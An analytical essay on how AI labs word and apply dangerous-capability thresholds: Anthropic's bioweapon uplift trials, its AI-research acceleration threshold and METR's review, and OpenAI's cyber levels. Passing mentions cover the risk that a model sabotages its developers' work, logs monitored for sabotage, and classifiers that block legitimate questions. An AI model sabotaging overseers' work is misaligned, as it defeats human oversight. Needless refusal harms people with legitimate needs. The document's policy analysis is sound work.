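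No model could have reached the upper mark of 5, because the control group scored 25 percent and even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic offered an alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 points, it was also impossible, since the largest possible gain was 75 points. If it means a score of 80 percent, a model could have reached it with a ratio of 3.2. On most readings, then, the trial could have shown that Opus 4 was below the threshold or left the question open, but it couldn't have shown that the model was above it.

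It's also unclear how much danger a score of 63 percent indicates. Every participant's plan, with or without Claude, contained critical failures, so a tester who counted only workable plans would have recorded zero in every group and found no uplift. Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are a very weak stand-in for real attacks, which also require materials, persistence and practical skill, but it used similar marks anyway to be conservative.

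The company's other tests gave mixed results. On long virology tasks that the model had to complete by itself, a score under 50 percent was meant to rule the threshold out and a score over 80 percent to rule it in. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one task and 72 percent on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 percent, both in the range that called for more evaluation. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of the 27 that would have caused concern. On a multiple-choice virology test, the cutoff was the average expert score of 22.1 percent. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had already exceeded it, and Anthropic had released that model under its lighter safeguards.

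No formula combined these results, and the decision didn't depend entirely on them. Anthropic explained that after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had decided to put stronger protections on its next top model even if it hadn't determined that they were necessary. It expected to need practice and wanted to be ready before the protections became mandatory. They included classifiers (separate models that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers), rewards for people who found ways around them, and tighter security against theft. In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its security had to withstand. It was still studying whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and reserved the right to remove them if it didn't.

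Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, was more definite in public. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, he described the model's performance in the trials as "significantly greater" than that of Google search and earlier models. In statistics, a significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce, and it can be very small if the trial is large. In the policy, "significantly" describes how much the help matters. Opus 4's lead over the internet was probably statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that it was significant in the policy's sense.

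### Novices on screen and in the laboratory

Later trials show how much the result depends on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems related to biosecurity. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent range 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did even better on their own, so the novices weren't using them to their full ability.

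The effect was far smaller in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind for the research group Active Site, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, including Opus 4, with the developers' safety classifiers off. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus, starting with accurate pipetting, and received goals but no instructions. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

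The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). At growing cells, 69 percent of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the group without it, but a gap that size could plausibly be due to chance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80 and 63 percent, a statistically significant difference.

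Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they designed after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The whole range is below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable a few months earlier, while Zhang and colleagues' central estimate is well above 2.8. Neither team set out to test Anthropic's figures, but someone could cite a controlled trial to argue that mid-2025 models were on either side of the line.

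The laboratory trial can't rule out a substantial effect on the core tasks. Its designers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete them. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The AI group also got further. Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 smaller steps, and at 21 of them, more of the AI group succeeded than of the internet group. An attacker with more than eight weeks might use that progress to complete the tasks, or might get stuck at the same final step as everyone else.

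In a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2025, ten employees without laboratory experience worked with either the internet alone or the internet and an OpenAI model. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, but with ten people, only a very large difference would have been.

Two possible explanations for why the models helped so little in the lab have different implications for a threshold. If the barrier is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing, better chatbots may not remove it. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. If the barrier is bad advice, it will shrink as models improve. The nonprofit SecureBio and the research organization RAND analyzed the participants' conversations. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez,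 Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports that the 2025 models often gave incorrect advice and that models from 2026 gave better advice.

Their SecureBio colleagues Jia, Bostock and Mak doubt that inexperience was ever much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), they argued that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The cell-growing result partly supports their argument, since more than half of the internet-only novices taught themselves a task that experts had expected to be hard, but the poor results on the core tasks count against it, at least for novices working part-time for eight weeks.

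A real attacker would have to find a laboratory, buy materials and decide what to make. The trial did all of this for its participants, so it probably overstates how often amateurs would succeed. But it also kept participants from studying at home or asking anyone for help, which an attacker could do. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by one of the trial's organizers, concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect. The Frontier Model Forum, which helped fund the trial, reported in 2025 that there was no agreed method for converting such results into estimates of risk.

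In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, biology experts and people with strong forecasting records associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If so, Anthropic's upper mark of 5 would correspond to about twice the present risk, and whether that is alarming or tolerable depends on how high the present risk is. The estimate should be treated with caution because the forecasters had predicted success rates for the original trial of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it, both far too high.

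### The threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has a separate threshold for weapons that nobody has made before. In March 2025 it introduced a version covering models that could "substantially uplift" weapons development by state programs with moderate resources. That wording had the same weakness as "significantly help". Anthropic rewrote the threshold in version 3.3 of its policy, in May 2026, to "better track the threat model of concern". Version 3.4, from July 2026, includes four footnotes clarifying the threshold.

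A model now meets the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing biological weapons. This means a well-resourced team could use the model to do everything from designing the weapon to deploying it, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programs, the specialists might number in the hundreds, and the baseline might be a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least comparable to COVID-19.

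The largest improvement is that the threshold no longer depends on an amount of uplift. A tester can examine whether the team still needs the specialist, instead of having to choose between ratios and percentage points. If a model halves the team's workload but the team must still recruit a specialist, the model is below the threshold. The footnotes also clarify that help for a lone student doesn't count, and neither does help with a weapon that could kill only a few people.

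The 2023 baseline prevents a problem that Anthropic called "frog-boiling" in the Opus 4 system card. Suppose each of five successive models raises a team's chance of success by 5 percentage points. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one will measure a 5-point increase each time and miss the 25-point total, which a comparison with the fixed baseline would show.

A drawback of a fixed baseline is that if a rival has already released an equally capable model for anyone to download, a new model may add almost nothing to the danger and still cross the threshold. Anthropic deals with this outside the threshold, by allowing its executives to argue that a model adds little risk because similar ones exist. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report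 containing it.

The new wording still leaves much to judgment. Three of the four footnotes give examples rather than limits, and "millions of dollars" could mean two million or two hundred million. "Currently the primary barrier" refers to the present, but the footnote on "otherwise" refers to 2023. If AI has made specialists less necessary since 2023, their expertise may no longer be the primary barrier, and on a strict reading a model that replaces them wouldn't count.

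"Substitute" is also ambiguous about how much of a specialist's help a model must replace. Suppose a team would succeed 40 percent of the time with the specialist, 15 percent with the model and 2 percent with neither. The model makes success more than seven times as likely, but still less than half as likely as it would be with the specialist. Or suppose that, with the model, the team still needs the specialist, but for two weeks instead of two years. It might find someone willing to consult for two weeks without asking what the work was for. The footnotes don't settle whether the model counts as a substitute in either case.

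No one can test the threshold directly either, because no responsible company will have a team build a new weapon. Anthropic can test parts of the work, or have experts write plans. In one such trial in 2026, biologists with PhDs scored an average of 64 percent with AI and 37 percent without it, and none of the plans was fully workable. The ratio, 1.7, is lower than novices achieved with Opus 4, but experts have less room to improve. Because the control group scored 37 percent, even a perfect score with AI would give a ratio of only 2.7, just under the level Anthropic once considered acceptable for novices. Such a trial can show that experts benefit, but concluding that they no longer need a specialist would take a further judgment.

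That judgment has fewer consequences for Anthropic itself than one might expect. If a model crosses the line, the company plans to cover more kinds of requests with protections at least as strong as those it uses for known weapons, and to brief policymakers on the most worrying threats. Its recommendation for the whole industry is far more demanding, but it doesn't commit to following it alone. Anthropic says developers should be able to withstand well-funded attackers, which would probably require security at around the fourth of RAND's five levels.

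### When a company cannot rule it out

Tests of either threshold will rarely give a clear answer, so the rule for unclear cases matters as much as the threshold's wording. With Opus 4, Anthropic treated "we cannot rule it out" as enough reason to apply the safeguards. OpenAI later used the same phrase about the cyber abilities of its model Astra.

The main defense of this rule is that leaving out needed safeguards is far worse than adding unneeded ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent an attack that does $100 billion in damage. They are worth the money if the chance of such an attack without them is greater than 1 in 10,000. A trial with 20 participants, or with 153, can't come close to measuring a probability that small, so a company that waited for proof would add safeguards too late. The Frontier Model Forum likewise favors testing more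 models than necessary because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an extra test.

Uplift trials are also slow. Active Site's began in June 2025, and by the time its results appeared in February 2026, the developers had released newer models. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was already outperforming 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew then how much of that skill a novice could use, and a company that waited for the laboratory results would have left its models without safeguards for most of a year. GovAI recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are urgently needed.

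The Active Site result is also the best example for critics of the rule. The models that participants used included Opus 4, for which Anthropic had activated its safeguards. If the small measured effect is accurate, the safeguards may have been unnecessary for novices in 2025. Anthropic conceded that its classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions and required additional computation. A comparison between the company's expenses and a catastrophe leaves out the harm to a biologist whose question about a vaccine gets blocked. But the laboratory trial came too late to inform the decision, and its margins of error were too wide to rule out the threshold anyway.

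A more serious objection is that "cannot rule out" doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. Nobody can rule out a 1-in-10,000 chance with the available tests, so the rule, taken literally, would apply to nearly every capable model. In practice, the company decides. Anthropic judged a ratio of 2.53 too close to its threshold and 1.70 far enough away, without having said beforehand where the cutoff between them would be. It could have promised safeguards whenever the 95 percent range extended past 2.8. On the assumptions used above, that rule would have produced the verdict Anthropic actually reached on each model, and outsiders could have checked its work.

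The rule also discourages better testing. A smaller trial has wider margins of error, which makes it harder to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. A company that is happy to apply the safeguards has little reason to pay for a better trial, so it may never find out whether its model was dangerous. This does not harm the public as long as the safeguards work, but regulators and other developers miss out on useful information.

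It's also easier to be cautious when caution doesn't delay a release. Anthropic had already built the safeguards for Opus 4 and could release the model on schedule. If a threshold called for a long delay, the company would have a strong incentive to resolve the same doubt by concluding that the model hadn't crossed it. Anthropic's decision on a different threshold, for AI that can do AI research, suggests how that might look. In February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed that threshold, while admitting that confidently ruling it out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its developers' work, which was close to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

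## Anthropic's "double the rate of progress"

The threshold that Anthropic found hard to judge for Claude Opus 4.6 concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company worries that models will help build better models, which will help even more, until dangerous abilities of every kind arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. Testing for this is harder than testing novices in a laboratory, because there is no control group of Anthropic researchers working without AI. The company rewrote the threshold three times between February and July 2026, and in November it announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold.

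### Four wordings

The table summarizes the wordings since March 2025. "Effective scaling" in the first row means growth in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms.

| Version | Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Lower level: a model can fully automate entry-level AI research. Higher level: a model can dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
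| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice as fast as its best sustained pace in the past |

An entry-level researcher is easy to picture, but it is hard to test whether a model can replace one, because the job can change as models improve. Suppose a model can do 95 percent of a junior researcher's tasks. It hasn't fully automated the job, but the company may start hiring juniors only for the other 5 percent, which changes the job the model would have to automate. Two weeks after Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, it published a new policy that dropped the level, though it noted that earlier or more easily measured thresholds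 might be worth adding.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) tied the baseline to fixed dates, which settled when the comparison period ended, but it was less clear about whose progress counted. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so progress since 2018 must mean the whole field's, yet the threshold concerned what "a model" could do, presumably inside one company. It was also unclear whether Anthropic meant the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers.

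Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled that in favor of progress, but replaced the dates with a baseline that nobody can observe, the rate the company would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". It also added a separate way to reach the threshold, which models would meet if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers for no more than about five times what the staff cost.

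Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, an unreleased model known as Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. The increase is informative, but the policy doesn't give a score that would amount to full substitution, so it is unknown how far the models are from that point.

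### From 9× to 81×

A footnote in version 3.1 defines "double the rate of progress" as fitting two baseline years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, which multiplies effective compute by 3 × 3 = 9. Two baseline years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so a company progressing at double the rate would multiply it by 81 in a single year.

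Doubling a growth rate of 9× per year gives 81× per year, not 18×, because this growth compounds. The rate is the logarithm of the yearly multiple, and the logarithm of 81 is twice the logarithm of 9.

Better research tools don't double the number of chips a company can buy. If compute still grows only 3× a year, algorithms must supply the remaining 81 ÷ 3 = 27×. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms must improve at three times their usual pace for overall progress to double.

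The factor of three depends on how much of normal progress comes from algorithms. If s is their share, measured in logarithms, and compute keeps growing as before, then the pace of algorithmic improvement must rise by a factor of

(1 + s) / s

In Anthropic's example, algorithms normally supply half of the progress (s = 1/2), so the factor is 3. The factor would be 2.5 if they supplied two thirds and 4 if they supplied one third.

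### What a doubling implies for researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, estimates how much AI would have to speed up the researchers themselves. She puts the necessary speed-up in algorithms at about 2.5 to 3 times, but uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it comes from AI.

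Researchers need to test their ideas, and tests need computation. Cotra assumes that labor and computation for experiments matter about equally, and combines them in a simple version of the Cobb-Douglas formula from economics:

A ∝ √(L · E)

A is the pace of algorithmic progress, L the amount of research labor and E the computation available for experiments. If E doesn't change, doubling A takes 4 times as much labor, and tripling it takes 9 times. So AI has to make researchers roughly 4 to 9 times as productive to double overall progress.

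That is enough to start the faster pace but not to sustain it. A company that progresses twice as fast uses up its easy ideas faster, and each new improvement takes more work than the last. Cotra therefore estimates that after several months of accelerated progress, keeping up the pace requires a speed-up of perhaps 10 times, though she calls this very uncertain. She compares it to researchers living through ten working days for every day in the outside world. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

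The result depends heavily on the assumption that labor and experiments are equally important. If labor accounted for a third of the formula and experiments for two thirds, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take 27 times the labor. If labor accounted for two thirds, it would take about 5 times the labor.

The formula also shows why Anthropic had to separate the two readings of version 3.0. If AI doubles researchers' productivity and nothing else changes, algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast, and in Anthropic's example effective compute grows about 14× a year instead of 9×. That is only 1.2 times the normal rate of progress. A company that read the threshold as doubled productivity would therefore reach it long before one that read it as doubled progress.

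### Two baselines

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires progress to be double both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended rate it has observed without such help. The table shows why the second comparison matters, using three invented cases in which the fastest extended rate in the past was 9× a year.

| Case | Rate without AI's help | Rate with AI's help | Double under 3.1? | Double under 3.4? |
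|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other sources of progress hold steady | 9× | 81× | Yes | Yes |
| Other sources of progress slow down | 3× | 9× | Yes | No |
| Other sources of progress speed up | 27× | 81× | No | No |

Anthropic revised the threshold because of the middle case, in which AI doubles progress but only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, perhaps caused by a shortage of chips or good ideas. The company explained that it wouldn't consider the threshold crossed in this case, since the two effects might keep cancelling out and leave the trend unchanged. It wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", the feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

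This reason is sensible, but the excluded case still carries risk. Half of the company's progress would come from AI, and if the slowdown ended, its models could suddenly improve much faster. Version 3.4 also requires that continuing the trend seem "likely to lead to" further acceleration, whereas 3.1 required only that it "could lead to" it. Both changes made the threshold harder to meet, and they took effect on July 8, a week before the date to which the August risk report applies.

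The third case shows why Anthropic kept the hypothetical baseline. If the company raised its computing budget enough to reach 27× a year without AI's help, then reaching 81× with AI would double its historical best rate of progress, but AI would have increased the rate by only a third.

Anthropic specified that the historical rate must cover at least three model generations. Otherwise, a single unusually good release could set an extremely high threshold. If one model had briefly improved at a pace of 81× a year, doubling that rate would mean 6,561× a year (81²). But the policy doesn't define a generation. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 might be two generations or two versions of one. Because Anthropic releases a new model every few months, counting each release as a generation could shorten the baseline from years to less than one year. The minimum also applies only to the baseline, and Anthropic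 didn't state how long the doubled rate has to last.

### "Observe or expect"

Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubled rate of progress. Including expected doublings makes sense for a danger that could grow quickly, because the company can strengthen its safeguards before the acceleration arrives. But the policy doesn't specify how soon or how likely the doubling must be. Someone who thinks the rate will probably double by 2030 already expects it, as does someone who thinks it will almost certainly double next month, though the policy was presumably meant to cover only the second case.

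The condition about causes is easier to satisfy because it need only be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to the automation of research or engineering. AI companies now write so much of their code with AI that this will nearly always be plausible. However, the sentence that introduces the test refers to acceleration for reasons that "likely" relate to automation. A 30 percent chance that AI is the main cause would meet the "plausible" standard but not the "likely" one.

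"AI aggregate capabilities" has no unit. The footnote uses effective compute only as an example, and outsiders can't directly measure a company's algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic and METR have relied mostly on test scores, staff surveys and internal data.

### Asking the staff

In its review of the February 2026 risk report, METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found the published evidence inadequate to support that conclusion. Part of that evidence was a survey of employees who used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed it, and cited METR's own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

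Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative, which would move the result of a 20-person survey by 5 percentage points. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It was persuaded mainly by later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research.

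METR's criticism of the argument mattered more than the miscounted answer. Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before then. The two-part test in version 3.1 covers both possibilities. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

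Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, raised similar questions about a later survey in which employees reported becoming four times as productive with Mythos. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what employees were asked and how long they spent answering, and urges Anthropic to state its own estimate in precisely defined terms. Under Cotra's formula, four times as much labor would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast. But an employee who reports a fourfold gain may be thinking only of writing code. If coding takes half of a researcher's week, and AI makes it instantaneous but doesn't speed up the other half, the researcher can get at most twice as much done.

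*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that by October 2026, employees voting with emoji reactions in informal polls put the average gain from the best internal model at about 12 times. Cotra notes that this agrees well with her estimate of 10. In her formula, it would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the agreement may be partly luck.

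### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the private version also contained the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From its figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

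In Anthropic's example, progress at exactly double the normal rate would multiply effective compute by 81 in a year. Progress at 1.97 times the normal rate would multiply it by about 76, and would reach 81 less than six days after the year ended. No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish the two rates.

The public statement was therefore defensible as a report of the central estimate, especially because Anthropic suspected that the estimate was too high. But Anthropic told the public that it was below the threshold, while telling METR privately that it might be above it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which seems right, because an executive or regulator who reads "not yet" will assume there is some time left.

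METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that, as of July 15, the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low but the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because faster research is a reason to prepare for later models but doesn't mean that the current ones can cause a catastrophe.

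### METR's estimate

METR published that review on November 5 together with a larger study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff had worked with the company from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined test scores for unreleased models, computing budgets and staffing data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The team didn't request or receive access to the unreleased models.

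Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. This range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied the assumptions about the tasks' relative difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

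The assumptions matter because they determine how much improvement a point on the index represents. Suppose a company's models gained 15 points in one year and 29 in the next, a ratio of 1.9. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the index assumes, the 29 points might represent only as much improvement as 17 of the previous year's points, a ratio of 1.1. Writing AECI into the policy would therefore make the threshold look more exact without settling whether progress had doubled.

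The estimate also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares METR's 1.9 with estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 in Anthropic's recent system cards, and attributes METR's higher figure to the inclusion of newer internal models. Mowshowitz thinks a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest model family, could explain the results for the public models alone, but that the internal models rule this out.

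A jump and a lasting acceleration can look alike for a while. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope also fit the data quite well. If the earlier slope was 15 points a year, the new one would be about 24. With a jump of, say, 5 points, the models would gain about 29 points in the first year, nearly double the earlier rate, but only 24 in the second. This is one commenter's reading, and METR had evidence that the commenter lacked. Still, it shows why the policy should specify how long a doubled rate has to last.

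Including models from other companies brings the estimate down to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists this among the study's important limitations. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would exaggerate the later increase, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The policy doesn't specify whether "the pace of AI progress" means Anthropic's pace or the field's, so a skeptic could argue that the lower figure applies.

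According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

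Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing how to speed up AI research could worsen the danger the threshold is about. The downside is that outsiders can examine the benchmark analysis, which supports any value from 1.1 to 2.9, but must trust METR on the evidence that made "about 2" the most likely answer.

### Two filings in eight days

On November 2, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. On November 6, Cotra wrote that Anthropic had probably already met it. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

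If the policy's wording is taken literally, it is odd that Anthropic's first filing said it expected to meet the threshold soon, because a company that expects to double its rate of progress has already met it. The most charitable explanation is that on November 2 Anthropic thought a doubling possible but not yet likely enough to count as an expectation. Its verdict could then have changed over the following eight days without any change in the facts.

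The main statements cover different periods and models:

| Statement | What it covers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public August report | The situation on July 15 | Faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| METR's review of that report | The same date | Plausibly over the threshold |
| First filing, November 2 | The near future | May imminently meet it |
| METR's study, November 5 | Progress since October 2025 | About twice the earlier rate |
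| Cotra, November 6 | The same progress | Over the threshold |
| Amended filing, November 10 | Future models and the overall rate | Met |

The only strict contradiction among these verdicts is between Anthropic and Cotra, who disagreed in the first week of November about whether the company had already crossed the threshold. The two baselines may partly explain why the verdicts differ. METR's estimate of a doubled rate and Cotra's summary of the test both use the historical baseline, but the policy also requires a comparison with the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help.

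METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If the old rate was 1 and the current rate is 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without AI would be 1.2. The current rate is then double the old rate but only about 1.7 times the rate without AI. If AI still accounted for 80 percent of the increase, progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before to be at least double both rates.

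On METR's central figures, Anthropic had not clearly observed a doubling in the policy's sense, though it could reasonably expect one if the trend continued. Anthropic hasn't given this calculation as its reason, and the figures are too rough to establish whether progress had doubled. That also depends on what "without AI" means. A company that had never used AI would still have plenty of easy ideas to try, but if Anthropic lost its AI tools tomorrow, it would already have used up many of those ideas, and its rate could fall below 1.2.

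An assessment in a system card can lead to another conclusion about whether the threshold has been met, because it covers one model while the threshold now concerns the pace of a whole company. If five successive models each contributed a fifth of the acceleration needed to double the rate of progress, Anthropic could truthfully report in each system card that the model hadn't doubled it, even though the five together had.

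### What meeting the threshold changed

For Anthropic itself, the policy attaches five plans to this threshold. The company will complete "moonshot" research projects on security, and it will keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of sabotage or misconduct. It will systematically assess its models' behavior, and improve its own search for ways around its safeguards until that search outperforms the outsiders it pays to do the same. It will also publish risk reports about all of this and have at least one outside expert review them.

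Much of this was under way before November. Anthropic announced in April that it had launched the security projects, and METR had already reviewed two risk reports. Meeting the threshold therefore didn't set off a sudden change. Anthropic may deserve credit for preparing early, but this also means the announcement required less of it than "dramatic acceleration" might suggest.

The recommendations for the whole industry go much further. At this level, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that well-resourced attackers, including ones backed by leading states, couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should be able to make the same argument about malicious insiders, including its own chief executive, and to show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these standards unilaterally.

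Anthropic does promise to delay development in two situations. If it has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions at least match theirs. Neither commitment applies if a close competitor has weak safeguards, or safeguards that Anthropic can't assess, though Anthropic could still choose to pause.

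Anthropic's duty to seek outside review depends on an unresolved question about the November announcement. When a risk report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, Anthropic must give an almost unredacted copy to an outside reviewer, who then publishes comments. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. That definition fit version 3.0, where a single model would cross the threshold, but it fits version 3.4 poorly because the rate of progress can double without any particular model causing it.

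If Anthropic met the threshold because of models that don't exist yet, it could argue that none of its current models is highly capable and that the next report needs no outside review. That reading would defeat the purpose of an early warning, and Anthropic promises outside review in its plans for this threshold anyway. But the sentence that requires the review refers to a model, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret it.

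## OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels for cyber capability

OpenAI also writes, applies and interprets its own thresholds. Two disputes in 2026 were about its levels for hacking ability. In February, critics accused the company of skipping safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required, and OpenAI replied that they had misread the text. In July, critics argued that its models had reached the framework's highest level, and OpenAI didn't say whether they were right.

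### The two definitions

An exploit is a way of using a software flaw to break into a system. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about yet, so no fix exists. A hardened system is one whose owner has strengthened it against attack.

OpenAI rates a model High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The model can do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations.

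There are also two routes to Critical. In the first, a model equipped with tools can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" without human intervention, and can do so "in many hardened real-world critical systems". In the second, a model needs only a high-level goal to plan and carry out "novel strategies" for whole cyberattacks on hardened targets.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
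| Kind of danger | Much more of an existing threat | A new kind of threat without precedent |
| Security against theft | Controls that meet a "High standard" | Standard not yet specified |
| Misuse by outsiders | Safeguards before external release | Standard not yet specified |
| Misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) | Safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" | Standard not yet specified |
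| Further development | May continue | Halt until OpenAI has specified the missing standards |

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* described High differently from its framework. A model would qualify if it could develop working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems", which sounds closer to Critical, or if it could "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy break-ins. The second condition is easier to meet than the framework's, because a model can assist a team of hackers without automating their work. The framework stayed the same, so OpenAI had two public descriptions of High when it first had to apply the level.

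### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

That happened in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High but treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out. Anthropic had used the same reasoning for Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons.

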